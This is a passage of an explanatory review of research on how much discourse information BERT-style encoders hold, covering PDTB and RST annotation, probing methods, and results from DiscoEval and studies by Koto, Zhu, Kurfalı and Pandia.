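# What BERT-based models know about discourse beyond the sentence, and what this means for judging long texts

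## Background: BERT, discourse and probing

BERT is a computer model that turns a written text into lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word. Google researchers released it in 2018, and it soon became a standard part of software that classifies, searches and compares text. People also use BERT and related models to grade machine-written text. Some methods compare the numbers for a machine-written summary with those for a human-written one, while others learn from human ratings how to turn the numbers into a score. A fair grade for a long text has to depend on whether its sentences follow from one another and form a coherent whole, as well as on the quality of each sentence. Linguists use the word "discourse" for language beyond the single sentence. Since 2019, researchers have been testing how much information about discourse BERT's numbers contain.

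### How BERT reads a text

BERT is an encoder, a transformer that reads the whole input in both directions and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models, and a token is a word or part of a word. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so a rarer word such as "flightless" enters the model as two tokens, "flight" and "less". Every input begins with an extra token, CLS, short for classification. Each token's initial vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second segment of the input.

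The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, 768 numbers in each vector and 110 million adjustable parameters; the large version has 24 layers and 340 million. In each layer the tokens exchange information through self-attention. From the current vector of every token i, the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that token i gives to token j is

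a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of the queries and keys (64 in the base version) and the sum runs over all tokens in the input. The weights for token i add up to 1, and the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, feeds into the token's next vector. Twelve of these calculations, known as attention heads, run side by side in every layer of the base version. In "She asked the bank for a loan", the vector for "bank" can therefore take in "loan", which comes later. A decoder model such as GPT-2, which reads left to right and predicts the next token, has no such access to what follows.

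Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on two tasks at once, using about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. One task is to fill in missing words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model then predicts the original tokens from the context on both sides. The program doesn't mask every chosen token because the mask token never appears when people use the model after training.

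The other task is next sentence prediction (NSP). Each training input holds two segments. In half of the inputs the second segment followed the first in the original text, and in the other half it comes from a random place in the corpus. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, a man goes to the store. The true continuation has him buying a gallon of milk, while the false one is about penguins. The model predicts which kind of pair it has been given from the final vector of the CLS token. By the end of training it was right 97% to 98% of the time, but researchers dispute whether the task teaches it anything useful. Devlin and colleagues add in a footnote that, because the CLS vector was trained with NSP, it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned, or trained further on a particular task.

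BERT can read at most 512 tokens at a time (its context window), or somewhat under 400 words of English. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the input's length, so Devlin and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens for the first 90% of the training steps and 512 for the rest. BERT therefore learned mostly from stretches of text about as long as a paragraph.

Several later models change this recipe, and discourse researchers often test them side by side:

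- RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but drops NSP. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained it on ten times as much text, in full-length sequences, and hid different words each time a passage came round.
- ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, which cuts the base version from 108 million to 12 million. In place of NSP, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, had it judge whether two consecutive segments stand in their original order.
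- ELECTRA learns to spot impostors. A small helper network replaces some tokens with plausible alternatives, and Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, trained the encoder to decide for every token whether it is original.
- BART joins an encoder to a decoder. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, trained the pair to restore documents after hiding spans of words and shuffling the sentences.

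### What holds a text together

Here is a short invented text, with its sentences numbered.

> (1) Mara closed her bakery in March. (2) She could not bake, because the oven had cracked. (3) She asked the bank for a loan. (4) The bank turned her down. (5) But it offered her a used oven on lease. (6) She reopened the bakery in May.

The text has two connectives, which are words that mark a link in meaning, or discourse relation. "Because" links the cracked oven to the lost baking, and "but" contrasts the bank's offer with its refusal. Most of the relations in the text have no connective, but a reader still understands that Mara closed the bakery because she could not bake, and that she asked for a loan for the same reason.

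The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles, records both kinds. Prasad, Miltsakaki and colleagues (2007) describe the procedure in *The Penn Discourse Treebank 2.0 Annotation Manual*. Annotators mark each connective in the text and the two stretches of text it relates. Where two neighbouring sentences in a paragraph have no connective, they infer the relation and write in the connective that best expresses it. In Mara's story they might put "because" between sentences 1 and 2, "so" between 2 and 3, "but" between 3 and 4, and "so" again between 5 and 6. They then label each relation using a hierarchy with four broad classes: temporal, contingency (which includes cause), comparison and expansion.

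Sometimes no connective fits. Had sentence 2 been "The bakery stood on Mill Lane", it would only have added a detail about something already mentioned, and the PDTB has a separate label for that. Of the 40,600 links in version 2.0, 18,459 have a written connective and 16,053 have one that the annotators supplied. Another 5,210 rest on a shared entity alone. In 254 cases the annotators found no link between the neighbours whatsoever. (The small remainder express the relation in some other wording.)

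The PDTB stops at pairs. Nothing in it would record that the first two sentences of Mara's story set out a problem and the other four tell how she solved it. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) does cover this, since it joins all the parts of a document into one tree. Bill Mann, Sandy Thompson and Christian Matthiessen began work on it around 1983 because, according to the RST site's *Introduction to RST*, they could find no theory of discourse detailed enough to guide a program that writes. The leaves of the tree are elementary discourse units (EDUs), usually clauses. Mara's story has seven, since sentence 2 splits at "because". Most joins in the tree link a nucleus, the part more essential to the writer's purpose, to a satellite that supports it. One reasonable tree looks like this:

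```
SOLUTIONHOOD
├─ satellite: VOLITIONAL CAUSE
│  ├─ nucleus:   1  Mara closed her bakery in March.
│  └─ satellite: NON-VOLITIONAL CAUSE
│     ├─ nucleus:   2  She could not bake,
│     └─ satellite: 3  because the oven had cracked.
└─ nucleus: VOLITIONAL CAUSE
   ├─ satellite: BACKGROUND
   │  ├─ satellite: 4  She asked the bank for a loan.
   │  └─ nucleus: CONCESSION
   │     ├─ satellite: 5  The bank turned her down.
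   │     └─ nucleus:   6  But it offered her a used oven on lease.
   └─ nucleus:   7  She reopened the bakery in May.
```

Solutionhood, the relation at the top, links a problem to its solution. A cause is volitional if the result comes about through someone's deliberate action. Mara's closing of the bakery has a volitional cause because she chose to close it, but her being unable to bake does not, because nobody chose that. Following the nuclei down from the top leads to unit 7, the reopening. Combining it with unit 1, the nucleus of the other branch, gives a fair summary of the story: "Mara closed her bakery in March. She reopened the bakery in May."

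The tree is a judgement about what the writer was trying to do, and another analyst might treat units 4 to 7 as a plain sequence of events. According to the RST site, the same text can have more than one analysis. The disagreement is large enough to matter for anyone who uses such trees as an answer key. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*, cite an accuracy of only 65.8% for people who try to reproduce the annotators' relation labels.

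Repeated mentions of the same people and things also make a text coherent. Centering theory, which Grosz, Weinstein and Joshi set out in full in *Centering* (1995), describes this kind of coherence. It ranks the entities in each sentence by grammatical role, with the subject first, then objects, then the rest. The highest-ranked entity that reappears in the next sentence is that sentence's center, roughly what it is about. From one sentence to the next, a writer can continue with the same center and keep it ranked first, retain it at a lower rank, or shift to a new one.

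| Sentence | Entities, in rank order | Center | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara, bakery | none yet | |
| 2 | Mara, oven | Mara | |
| 3 | Mara, bank, loan | Mara | continue |
| 4 | bank, Mara | Mara | retain |
| 5 | bank, Mara, used oven | bank | shift |
| 6 | Mara, bakery | Mara | shift |

Grosz and colleagues proposed two rules. The first is that if a sentence uses a pronoun for anything from the sentence before, it must use one for its center. The second is that runs of continuing are better than runs of retaining, which are better than runs of shifting. They illustrate this with two versions of a story, with the same facts, about a man called John who goes to a music store to buy a piano. The version that stays with John reads well, while the one that switches between John and the store is harder to read, which they attribute to the extra inferences the reader has to make. By 1995,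 experiments with readers had supported the preference for pronouns, but none had confirmed the ranking of the three moves.

### Local and global coherence

Local coherence is how well each sentence connects to the sentences next to it. Global coherence is how well the parts of a whole text fit together in order and purpose. For Grosz and colleagues, global coherence depends on intentions, in that a text has an overall purpose and each of its segments has its own purpose that serves the larger one.

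It is easy to damage either and leave the other largely alone. Change "because" to "although" in sentence 2, and Mara could not bake, although the oven had cracked. That link is now nonsense, but the story still runs from closure to loan to reopening. Now keep the first two sentences as they were and let the rest wander:

> Mara closed her bakery in March. She could not bake, because the oven had cracked. The oven came from a foundry in Leeds. The foundry also casts bells. One of its bells hangs in the town hall. The town hall reopened in May.

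Every sentence here follows on from something in the one before it, and any neighbouring pair would look normal by itself, though the constant shifts would count against the text in centering theory. But the text as a whole has no point. The RST site describes a coherent text as one in which every part has an evident reason for being there, and the bell has no such reason. A grader that looked only at neighbouring sentences could still give this text a respectable mark.

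### Four ways to probe

Researchers use probes, which are tests for information inside a trained model, because nobody can identify discourse relations by looking at BERT's 768 numbers. The studies of discourse rely on four kinds of probe.

The commonest is a small classifier. The researcher runs texts through the encoder, freezes it so that its parameters cannot change, and trains the classifier to predict some property of the text from the vectors alone. Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, did this for seven models and seven tasks. Applied to Mara's story, their tasks would be to

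- pick the true next sentence out of four,
- put shuffled sentences back in order,
- supply a missing connective,
- say which of two joined units is the nucleus,
- name the relation between them,
- find the boundaries between EDUs,
- choose the better of two endings.

They repeated each test on all 12 layers of every model, so the method can suggest whether the information is present and in which layers. For most tasks they gave the classifier BERT's CLS vector, an awkward choice given the footnote by Devlin and colleagues, but they also ran a version that averages all the token vectors.

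The classifier has to be weak, or it may learn the task by itself. In *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations*, Chen, Chu and Gimpel (2019) tried classifiers with extra layers and got noisier comparisons, so for most tasks they used logistic regression, which does little more than compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. To classify the PDTB relation between two sentences, they gave the classifier both sentence vectors, their element-by-element product and their absolute difference. They used the PDTB to test for local information and RST trees to test for information about the whole document.

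Zhu and colleagues trained a probe to recover 24 features of a document's RST tree, such as its depth and the number of times each relation occurs. They added a useful control by training the same probe on vectors that assign every word a fixed set of random numbers. Anything the probe can recover from these vectors comes from the identity of the words, not from the encoder's processing of their context. The context window limits this kind of study too, and Zhu and colleagues had to leave out every text longer than 512 tokens.

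A masked-word probe needs no classifier, because it uses the task BERT was trained on, predicting hidden words. For example, a researcher can hide the connective in "The bank turned her down. But it offered her a used oven on lease" and check whether the model gives "but" a higher probability than "so". Since the model gets no new training, this is a zero-shot test, and a good result shows that BERT's own predictions respond to the relation between the sentences. The probe only works where one or two words can mark the relation, which excludes most relations between paragraphs.

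Researchers can look for structure in the attention weights by averaging those between the tokens of each pair of EDUs. This gives a table, seven by seven for Mara's story, of how strongly each unit draws on every other. Masking gives a similar table. For example, the researcher records the vectors for unit 6, hides unit 5, records the vectors again and measures how far they have moved. A standard algorithm then finds the tree that best fits the table, and the researcher compares it with a human analyst's tree. This can reveal structure that nobody trained the model to produce. The result means little, though, unless the tree matches the analyst's better than a chain baseline does, which attaches every unit to its neighbour regardless of what the text says.

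The remaining method compares the scores that a model gives to a sound text and a damaged one. A decoder model supplies a score directly, in the form of the probability of the whole text. For an encoder, the usual substitute is to hide each token in turn and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the right answers:

score(T) = Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | the rest of T).

The model passes if it scores the sound text higher than the damaged one, which guessing would achieve half the time. The type of damage determines what is tested. Swapping "because" for "although" tests a single link, while shuffling whole paragraphs leaves most links between sentences intact and tests something closer to global coherence. Chen and colleagues combined damage with a classifier. They took six consecutive sentences from Wikipedia, replaced one of the middle four with a sentence from another article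 on a similar topic, and trained a classifier on the frozen vectors to tell damaged passages from intact ones. Of the four kinds of probe, comparing sound and damaged texts is closest to what a metric has to do when it grades a long text.

Researchers have interpreted the results in two ways. Some think that encoders such as BERT learn real knowledge of discourse from running text, and that a suitable probe can detect it. Others think that these encoders learn surface cues, such as connectives and repeated words, and links between neighbouring sentences, but little that spans a whole text.

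## The case that BERT encodes relations between sentences

BERT's training texts carry no labels for cause, contrast or any other discourse relation. If a simple classifier can identify the relation between two passages from BERT's frozen vectors, and does so better than it can from vectors that record only which words occur, then BERT has learned something about relations from unlabeled text. The main evidence that BERT encodes discourse comes from three studies of this kind, by Zhu and colleagues, Koto and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, who called their suite of seven tasks DiscoEval.

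### Naming the relation between two passages

For two of the DiscoEval tasks, Chen and colleagues took pairs of neighbouring sentences from the PDTB and trained a classifier to identify the relation between them. In the first task, the pairs originally had a connective, which the researchers deleted. Given "The bank turned her down. But it offered her a used oven on lease" without the "but", the classifier would have to pick contrast out of 12 possible relations. In the second task, the writer had used no connective, and there were 11 possible relations. BERT-Large scored 44.3% on the first task and 43.6% on the second. The classifier had no connective to use in either task, so it must have found some trace of the relation in the rest of the two sentences.

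Another task uses RST trees. The classifier receives vectors for two branches that an analyst has joined and must predict the label on the join, for example that "because the oven had cracked" gives the cause of "She could not bake". If a branch holds several EDUs, its vector is the average of their vectors.

The other four tasks concern the place and order of sentences. The table gives the accuracy for all seven, with two older encoders for comparison. ELMo, from 2018, uses recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Skip-thought turns a sentence into a vector and learns by predicting the sentences before and after it.

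| Task | Skip-thought | ELMo | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation, connective deleted | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.3 |
| Relation, no connective in the original | 40.2 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| Label in an RST tree | 59.7 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| Original position of a moved sentence | 47.5 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| Order of two neighbouring sentences | 64.6 | 65.6 | 69.3 |
| Passage with or without a foreign sentence | 55.2 | 60.7 | 59.6 |
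| Sentence from an abstract or from the body of a paper | 77.5 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| Average | 54.8 | 56.2 | 58.6 |

BERT-Large had the highest average, but only by 2.4 points over ELMo. Skip-thought, a much simpler model, did slightly better than BERT-Large on RST labels, and ELMo did slightly better at detecting foreign sentences.

DiscoEval's design probably understates what BERT can do. Chen and colleagues encoded each sentence separately, so BERT's attention could not link words across sentences, and only the classifier compared the sentences. The scores therefore measure how much information a single sentence's vector contains about the surrounding text, not what BERT can work out when it reads two sentences together. Chen and colleagues also used the CLS vector, averaged over all layers, although BERT's developers had warned that this vector means little before fine-tuning.

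Koto and colleagues got higher scores on similar questions. The table shows their accuracies for the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks, alongside the score for always giving the most common answer, calculated from each task's label counts.

| Task | Commonest answer | BERT, layer 1 | BERT, best layer | RoBERTa, layer 1 | RoBERTa, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing connective (15 options) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
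| Nucleus (3 options) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| RST relation (18 options) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

BERT's best layers do far better on all three tasks than always choosing the most common answer would. They also beat the best layers of ALBERT, GPT-2, BART and T5, an encoder-decoder model trained on 750 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16. These results are the most favourable to the view that BERT encodes relations. However, the analyst's tree determines which two units the classifier has to relate, so BERT does not have to identify which parts of a document belong together.

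### What the encoder adds to the words

A classifier could get part of these scores from the words alone. For example, "could not" followed by "cracked" suggests a cause, regardless of how the encoder processes them. Supporters of BERT can reply that the scores rise in deeper layers. The words are already in the input, so if they were enough, the later layers should not improve the scores.

Chen and colleagues tested each layer of BERT's base version separately, numbering them from 0 to 11. The best layer's number averaged 8.9 across the DiscoEval tasks, compared with 5.0 across a set of sentence-level tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or how similar two sentences are. They suggest that the deeper layers capture higher-level structure, which discourse tasks need.

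The rise can also be explained by how the CLS token works. It starts with the same vector for every text and collects information about the words through attention, layer by layer, so a probe that uses only CLS will do badly in the lowest layers even on tasks that can be solved from a list of the words. Koto and colleagues used the CLS vector for BERT, and the table above shows its score on RST relations rising from 0.38, about what always guessing the most common relation would score, to 0.65. For RoBERTa they averaged the vectors of all the tokens, and the score rises only from 0.55 to 0.61, so the probe gets most of its final score from the words and a single round of attention.

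In DiscoEval, though, the CLS token's delay in picking up word information can't explain the whole rise in accuracy. The CLS vector did best on the similarity tasks at layer 3, so it must have held a good deal about the words by then. Accuracy on RST labels still rose from 47.6% at layer 3 to 59.0% at layer 9, and accuracy on relations without a connective rose from 35.6% at layer 3 to 42.3% at layer 8. Something in the middle layers besides the arrival of word information makes relations easier to read from the CLS vector.

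Zhu and colleagues tested how well their probe does on random word vectors. They needed many more texts than the 385 documents in the main English corpus of RST trees, so they ran an automatic RST parser over 50,000 film reviews. They dropped reviews that had malformed trees or were too long for BERT, which left 40,833. They took 24 features from each tree. Eighteen count the relations of each type, four are the mean and variance of two measures of tree depth, and two are the mean and variance of EDU length. They scaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

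Their probe has to turn a review of any length into a prediction of these features. It begins by shrinking each token's vector, which has 768 numbers in BERT, to 10 numbers with a learned matrix W₁. If X holds the token vectors, one to a row, the probe then computes

A = (XW₁)ᵀ(XW₁),

which is a table of 10 by 10. To fill each cell, the probe multiplies two of the 10 numbers for every token and adds up the products over the whole review. A second learned matrix, W₂, turns the 100 cells, written out as one list a, into predictions for a group of m features v. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

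loss = (1/m) · E‖W₂ᵀa − v‖².

This is the squared error per feature, averaged over the reviews. With all 24 features, the two matrices have about 10,000 parameters, few enough to limit what the probe can learn on its own.

A is a sum over tokens, so it doesn't depend on their order. If the word vectors are fixed, the probe therefore gets only word counts.

A probe that always predicted the average would have a loss of about 1, since the features have a variance of 1. (The researchers list a loss of 1,101.5 for guessing the average, which can't be on the same scale.) With the random vectors, the loss was 0.724, so word counts and length account for more than a quarter of the variation in the features even without an encoder. FastText word vectors, which reflect a word's meaning but not the sentence around it, lowered the loss only to 0.699. BERT, its multilingual version and RoBERTa had lower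 losses than all the fixed word vectors in almost every layer, so context does contribute something.

It is harder to say what that something is. Counts of relations do not record where in the text the relations occur, so shuffling the paragraphs of a review does not change the number of causes and contrasts inside them. Koto and colleagues similarly object that such counts are unlikely to capture how sentences connect and that they ignore which unit is the nucleus.

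The parser's labels, against which the models are tested, are also unreliable. According to Zhu and colleagues, the best parsers of the time labelled little more than 60% of relations correctly, and most were trained on Wall Street Journal articles, which are tidier than film reviews. In one review the parser mistook the interjection "well" for a summary, and in another it split a sentence after "i wish i". Because such a parser relies on wording and punctuation, the features it produces may be easier to predict from surface cues than a human analyst's would be. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the corpus of 385 documents and got a similar ranking of models with lower losses. They acknowledge that the lower losses might be due to overfitting, which is a real danger with 10,000 parameters and so few texts.

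### Where a sentence belongs

Four of the DiscoEval tasks test whether sentence vectors reveal more than a relation between two given passages. In one, Chen and colleagues took five consecutive sentences, moved one to the front, and trained the classifier to predict its original position. If they took the first five sentences of Mara's story and moved "The bank turned her down" to the front, the correct answer would be fourth place. Random guessing would be 20% accurate, and BERT-Large reached 53.8%.

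However, a sentence's wording often hints at its position. "Mara closed her bakery in March" introduces someone by name, as openings often do, while "The bank turned her down" needs an earlier sentence to identify "her". To measure how much such clues help, the researchers removed the other four sentences. They ran this test on their own encoder, a recurrent network trained to predict neighbouring sentences. Using its vectors, the classifier was right 47.3% of the time with all five sentences and 43.2% with the moved sentence alone, so it achieved most of its advantage over guessing without comparing sentences. Nobody ran this test on BERT, which may differ, but much of its 53.8% could also come from the moved sentence alone.

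The task of telling whether a sentence comes from the abstract of a scientific paper or from the middle is even further from testing relations between sentences, because the classifier receives only one sentence. BERT-Large's highest DiscoEval score, 80.4%, is on this task. That score raises the model's average, but it shows only that abstracts have a recognisable style.

In the foreign-sentence task, a model must compare sentences to tell whether one of six comes from another text. The passages come from Wikipedia and a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system. BERT-Large scored 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

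Chen and colleagues also had a native speaker of English complete 50 items from each source in three of the tasks. Each cell gives the speaker's accuracy followed by BERT-Large's.

| Task | Wikipedia | Abstracts | Stories | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a moved sentence | 84 / 50.7 | 76 / 47.3 | 94 / 63.4 | – |
| Order of two sentences | 64 / 70.4 | 72 / 66.8 | 96 / 70.8 | – |
| Foreign sentence | 98 / 65.1 | – | – | 74 / 54.2 |

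The overall human score reported for the foreign-sentence task is 87.0%, though the two scores in the table average 86%. The overall human scores for position and order also seem to have been swapped. The gap between the human and BERT-Large is largest where the whole passage matters. On Wikipedia passages, the human made one error in 50 items when looking for foreign sentences, while BERT-Large was wrong about a third of the time. BERT-Large did better than the human only in ordering two neighbouring sentences from Wikipedia, and that difference could be due to chance, since the human's 64% on 50 items has a standard error of about 7 points. The human scores also come from a single reader, which makes them weak evidence of how well people do on these tasks.

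The foreign-sentence result depends heavily on the classifier. A linear classifier adds up a separate contribution from each of the six vectors, so it can learn that a certain kind of sentence is likely to be foreign, but not that the fifth sentence doesn't fit the fourth. With their own encoder, the researchers got 52.0% accuracy from it, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 61.0% when they added a layer of 2,000 units between the vectors and the answer, which allows the classifier to combine information from different sentences. They used this larger classifier for every encoder on the task, including BERT.

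This result can support either side. The vectors evidently contain enough information to detect some mismatches, or the larger classifier could not have found them. But the classifier learned to detect them from thousands of labelled passages, and a classifier of that size might learn a good deal from almost any vectors. Researchers can check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random.

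Koto and colleagues gave BERT two to eight consecutive sentences from a news article together with a candidate for the next sentence, and a classifier had to pick the true one out of four. Accuracy was at least 95% from BERT's fourth layer on and 99% in its last. BERT was trained partly on next sentence prediction, but RoBERTa, which was not, still reached 96%. Every model except T5 scored at least 80%, apart from the early layers of BERT and ALBERT.

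The researchers themselves consider this task easy. In their example, the context is about a cruise ship that capsized in China with hundreds of passengers on board. The true next sentence is about a search for people still missing, while the false ones are about a television channel, opposition candidates and a bombing. Anyone who keeps track of the topic will choose correctly without working out how the sentences are related.

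Putting sentences in order removes that shortcut, because all of them are about the same thing. Koto and colleagues shuffled between three and seven sentences and measured how well a probe restored them with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of sentences and d is the distance of each from its proper place. A perfect order gives 1 and random orders average 0. On English news, ρ reached 0.35 for BERT, 0.39 for RoBERTa, 0.41 for BART and 0.43 for ELECTRA, each in its best layer. For a sense of scale, take the first four sentences of Mara's story and slide the opening into third place:

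> She could not bake, because the oven had cracked. She asked the bank for a loan. Mara closed her bakery in March. The bank turned her down.

This order has a ρ of exactly 0.4. The scores also fell as the number of sentences grew, and the researchers conclude that none of the models is good at modelling discourse across several sentences.

In the ordering task, the probe reached a correlation of 0.28 using only BERT's first layer. It averages the token vectors, so it could use information that had not yet accumulated in the CLS token. The other eleven layers together added only 0.07, a much smaller gain than for connectives or RST relations. What BERT computes about pairs of passages seems to help little with ordering a longer sequence.

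The ceiling of about 0.4 may be partly due to the use of English news text. BERT models for other languages scored higher on Wikipedia text, reaching 0.45 in Chinese, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.65 in German. But the first layer of the German model already scored 0.58, so the most likely reason for the higher scores is that encyclopedia articles follow a regular pattern. Koto and colleagues did not test English Wikipedia text, so their results cannot separate the effect of language from that of genre.

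### Encoders and decoder models

If reading in both directions helps a model represent relations, encoders should do better in these tests than decoders, and Zhu and colleagues found that they did. The three BERT-type models had low losses in nearly all layers, with slightly worse results at the very top and bottom. GPT-2 did much worse. XLNet, which learns to predict the words of a text in shuffled orders, also did worse than the BERT-type models, but by less.

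Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for each. A clause's role often depends on what comes after it. Readers learn that "She could not bake" is a result only when they reach "because", and GPT-2's vectors for those four words cannot reflect the later word. XLNet gets context from both sides during training, but seeing a sentence's words in a different order can suggest a different meaning, and they think this variety makes the rhetorical information harder to decode.

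Some of their results do not fit this account well. XLM, which also learns by filling in masked words, did well on the smaller corpus but gave erratic results on the film reviews, where some of its layers did worse than random word vectors. Several layers of GPT-2 and XLNet also did worse than the random vectors. Zhu and colleagues say that the probe fails to detect the features in such cases, and the results don't support a stronger conclusion. A decoder model's vectors still depend on the words in the text, and it would be odd if they contained less information about discourse than arbitrary numbers. The loss measures how easily this small probe can extract the features from a model's vectors, which may vary between models for reasons unrelated to discourse.

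Koto and colleagues' results only partly support the ranking. When they rescaled the scores on each task and averaged them, RoBERTa and the encoder half of BART came out best, with BERT close behind in layers 7 to 10, and they write that GPT-2 struggles. In the unscaled scores, though, GPT-2 is only slightly behind on two of the tasks. Its best layer has an accuracy of 0.60 in classifying RST relations, against 0.61 for RoBERTa and 0.65 for BERT, and 0.52 in predicting the missing connective, against 0.54 for RoBERTa.

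The models differ widely in how well they find the boundaries between EDUs. On F1, which counts both missed and false boundaries and is 1 at best, RoBERTa reached 0.92 and GPT-2 only 0.42. BART allows a closer comparison, because its two halves were trained together on the same text. Its encoder scored up to 0.89, while its left-to-right decoder never got above 0.47. Yet both halves named RST relations equally well, at 0.62. Seeing the next word helps a model decide whether a clause has just ended, but it appears to matter much less for saying how clauses are related once their boundaries are given.

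BERT itself was poor at finding boundaries, with a best score of 0.56, so reading in both directions does not guarantee success either. ALBERT's results show how much the choice of vector matters. Although ALBERT was trained on the order of segments, its correlation on sentence ordering fell from 0.33 in the second layer to 0.13 in the last, and its last-layer F1 score for boundaries was 0.11. For both tasks, the probe uses the vectors of ordinary tokens. On the five tasks that use the CLS vector, ALBERT's last layer was its best. The top layers seem to concentrate information about discourse in that one vector, so a probe of other vectors would detect almost none of it.

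With BERT-Large, the best score rose modestly, from 0.65 to 0.68 for RST relations and from 0.59 to 0.63 for connectives. Scores followed almost the same pattern across the layers as in the smaller model.

### Other languages

Scores also rise from early to later layers in other languages, which makes it less likely that the English results are an accident of one model or corpus. Koto and colleagues ran most of their tasks on separate BERT models for Chinese, German and Spanish. In the first four layers of the Chinese model, the classifier did no better than always guessing the most common answer, scoring 0.36 for connectives and 0.53 for the nucleus. In later layers these scores rose to 0.46 and 0.64. For RST relations, the German model rose from 0.16 to 0.35 and the Spanish one from 0.29 to 0.56. Scores can't be compared between languages, because the Chinese corpus distinguishes 4 relations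 and the German one 31, with fewer than 1,900 training examples. But in every language the best layer for relations was between the seventh and the tenth. The flat scores in the early layers are again partly due to the CLS vector, which gathers information from the text only gradually.

With a multilingual encoder, a classifier can be put to a harder test: it learns relations in one language and has to recognise them in another. A classifier that had learned only English phrasing would do badly in Russian. Kurfalı and Östling (2021), in *Probing Multilingual Language Models for Discourse*, ran this test with seven encoders on five tasks, covering 22 languages. Two of the tasks involved classifying discourse relations, one in the style of RST and the other in the style of the PDTB. The PDTB task had no connectives and used only the four broad classes.

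The strongest encoder was the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, which applies RoBERTa's training method to 100 languages. After training on English, it correctly classified 72.9% of RST relations in English and an average of 53.5% in six other languages. On the PDTB classes, its F1 score out of 100 was 65.4 in English and averaged 52.3 in seven other languages. Multilingual BERT's scores fell further between English and the other languages, from 66.7% to 42.8% on RST relations and from 53.6 to 39.9 on the PDTB classes.

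Much of what the encoders learned about relations in English therefore carried over to other languages. Part of the loss may come from the annotations rather than the encoders, because analysts in different countries annotate RST trees differently. Kurfalı and Östling had to convert all the corpora to a common set of 18 relations. German had the worst RST score for most of the encoders, but was among the best languages at deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. Similarity to English in grammar or geography predicted the results only weakly.

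These figures are weaker evidence of what BERT itself knows than those from frozen vectors, because Kurfalı and Östling fine-tuned the encoders. The models could therefore learn about relations from about 17,000 labelled examples for each of the two tasks. Even so, Kurfalı and Östling write that modern encoders have trouble capturing how sentences interact, whether in one language or in several.

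More recent work studies decoder models. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) mapped the labels of corpora in 13 languages onto 17 shared relations and probed 23 such models. For every attention head, they took the highest weight within each of the two passages and the highest weight between them, then trained a small classifier to predict the relation from these numbers alone. Larger models generally did better, and the middle layers generalized best across languages.

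For comparison, they fine-tuned the base version of XLM-RoBERTa, using a design that had won a 2021 contest in classifying relations. It averaged 47.9%, while the probe on a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had not been fine-tuned averaged 49.1%. The best of the larger models beat the encoder by up to 10.3 points. The comparison is uneven, because even the smaller Llama has about eleven times as many parameters as the encoder. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has to see later words before it can represent how two passages are related.

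## The case that BERT relies on surface cues

A model can often supply a missing connective without identifying how two statements are related. In "She would reopen the bakery ___ the bank lent her the money", "would" in one clause and a past tense in the other make "if" a good guess, whatever the clauses are about. Such cues are common in ordinary text. Sceptics argue that BERT learned to use them because they are enough to predict most hidden words, and that its good scores on discourse tests come largely from using these cues.

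Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021), in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, made the most direct case that BERT relies on surface cues. They masked connectives and tested how well two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa and four of ALBERT predicted them. They began with newspaper text, then used short texts written so that the wording offered few clues to the missing connective.

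### Filling gaps in newspaper text

Pandia and colleagues took 17,476 passages from the PDTB that contain a one-word connective. They counted a model as right if it gave the original word a higher probability than any of the 65 other connectives on their list. Random guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time, so the overall scores look impressive, but they vary widely from one relation to another.

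| Model | All passages | Conjunction (such as "and") | Succession (such as "after") | Contra-expectation (such as "but") | Result (such as "so") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| BERT-large | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

When BERT-base was wrong, its answer was "and" 48% of the time. "And" can join almost any two statements, so it is a safe guess for a model trained to predict words. This habit also inflates the score for conjunction, because a model that always answered "and" would do well there without using the passage. But it can't fully explain the weak scores on result. "And" made up only 5% of ALBERT-xxlarge's wrong answers, yet that model still found the right word in just 29% of the result passages.

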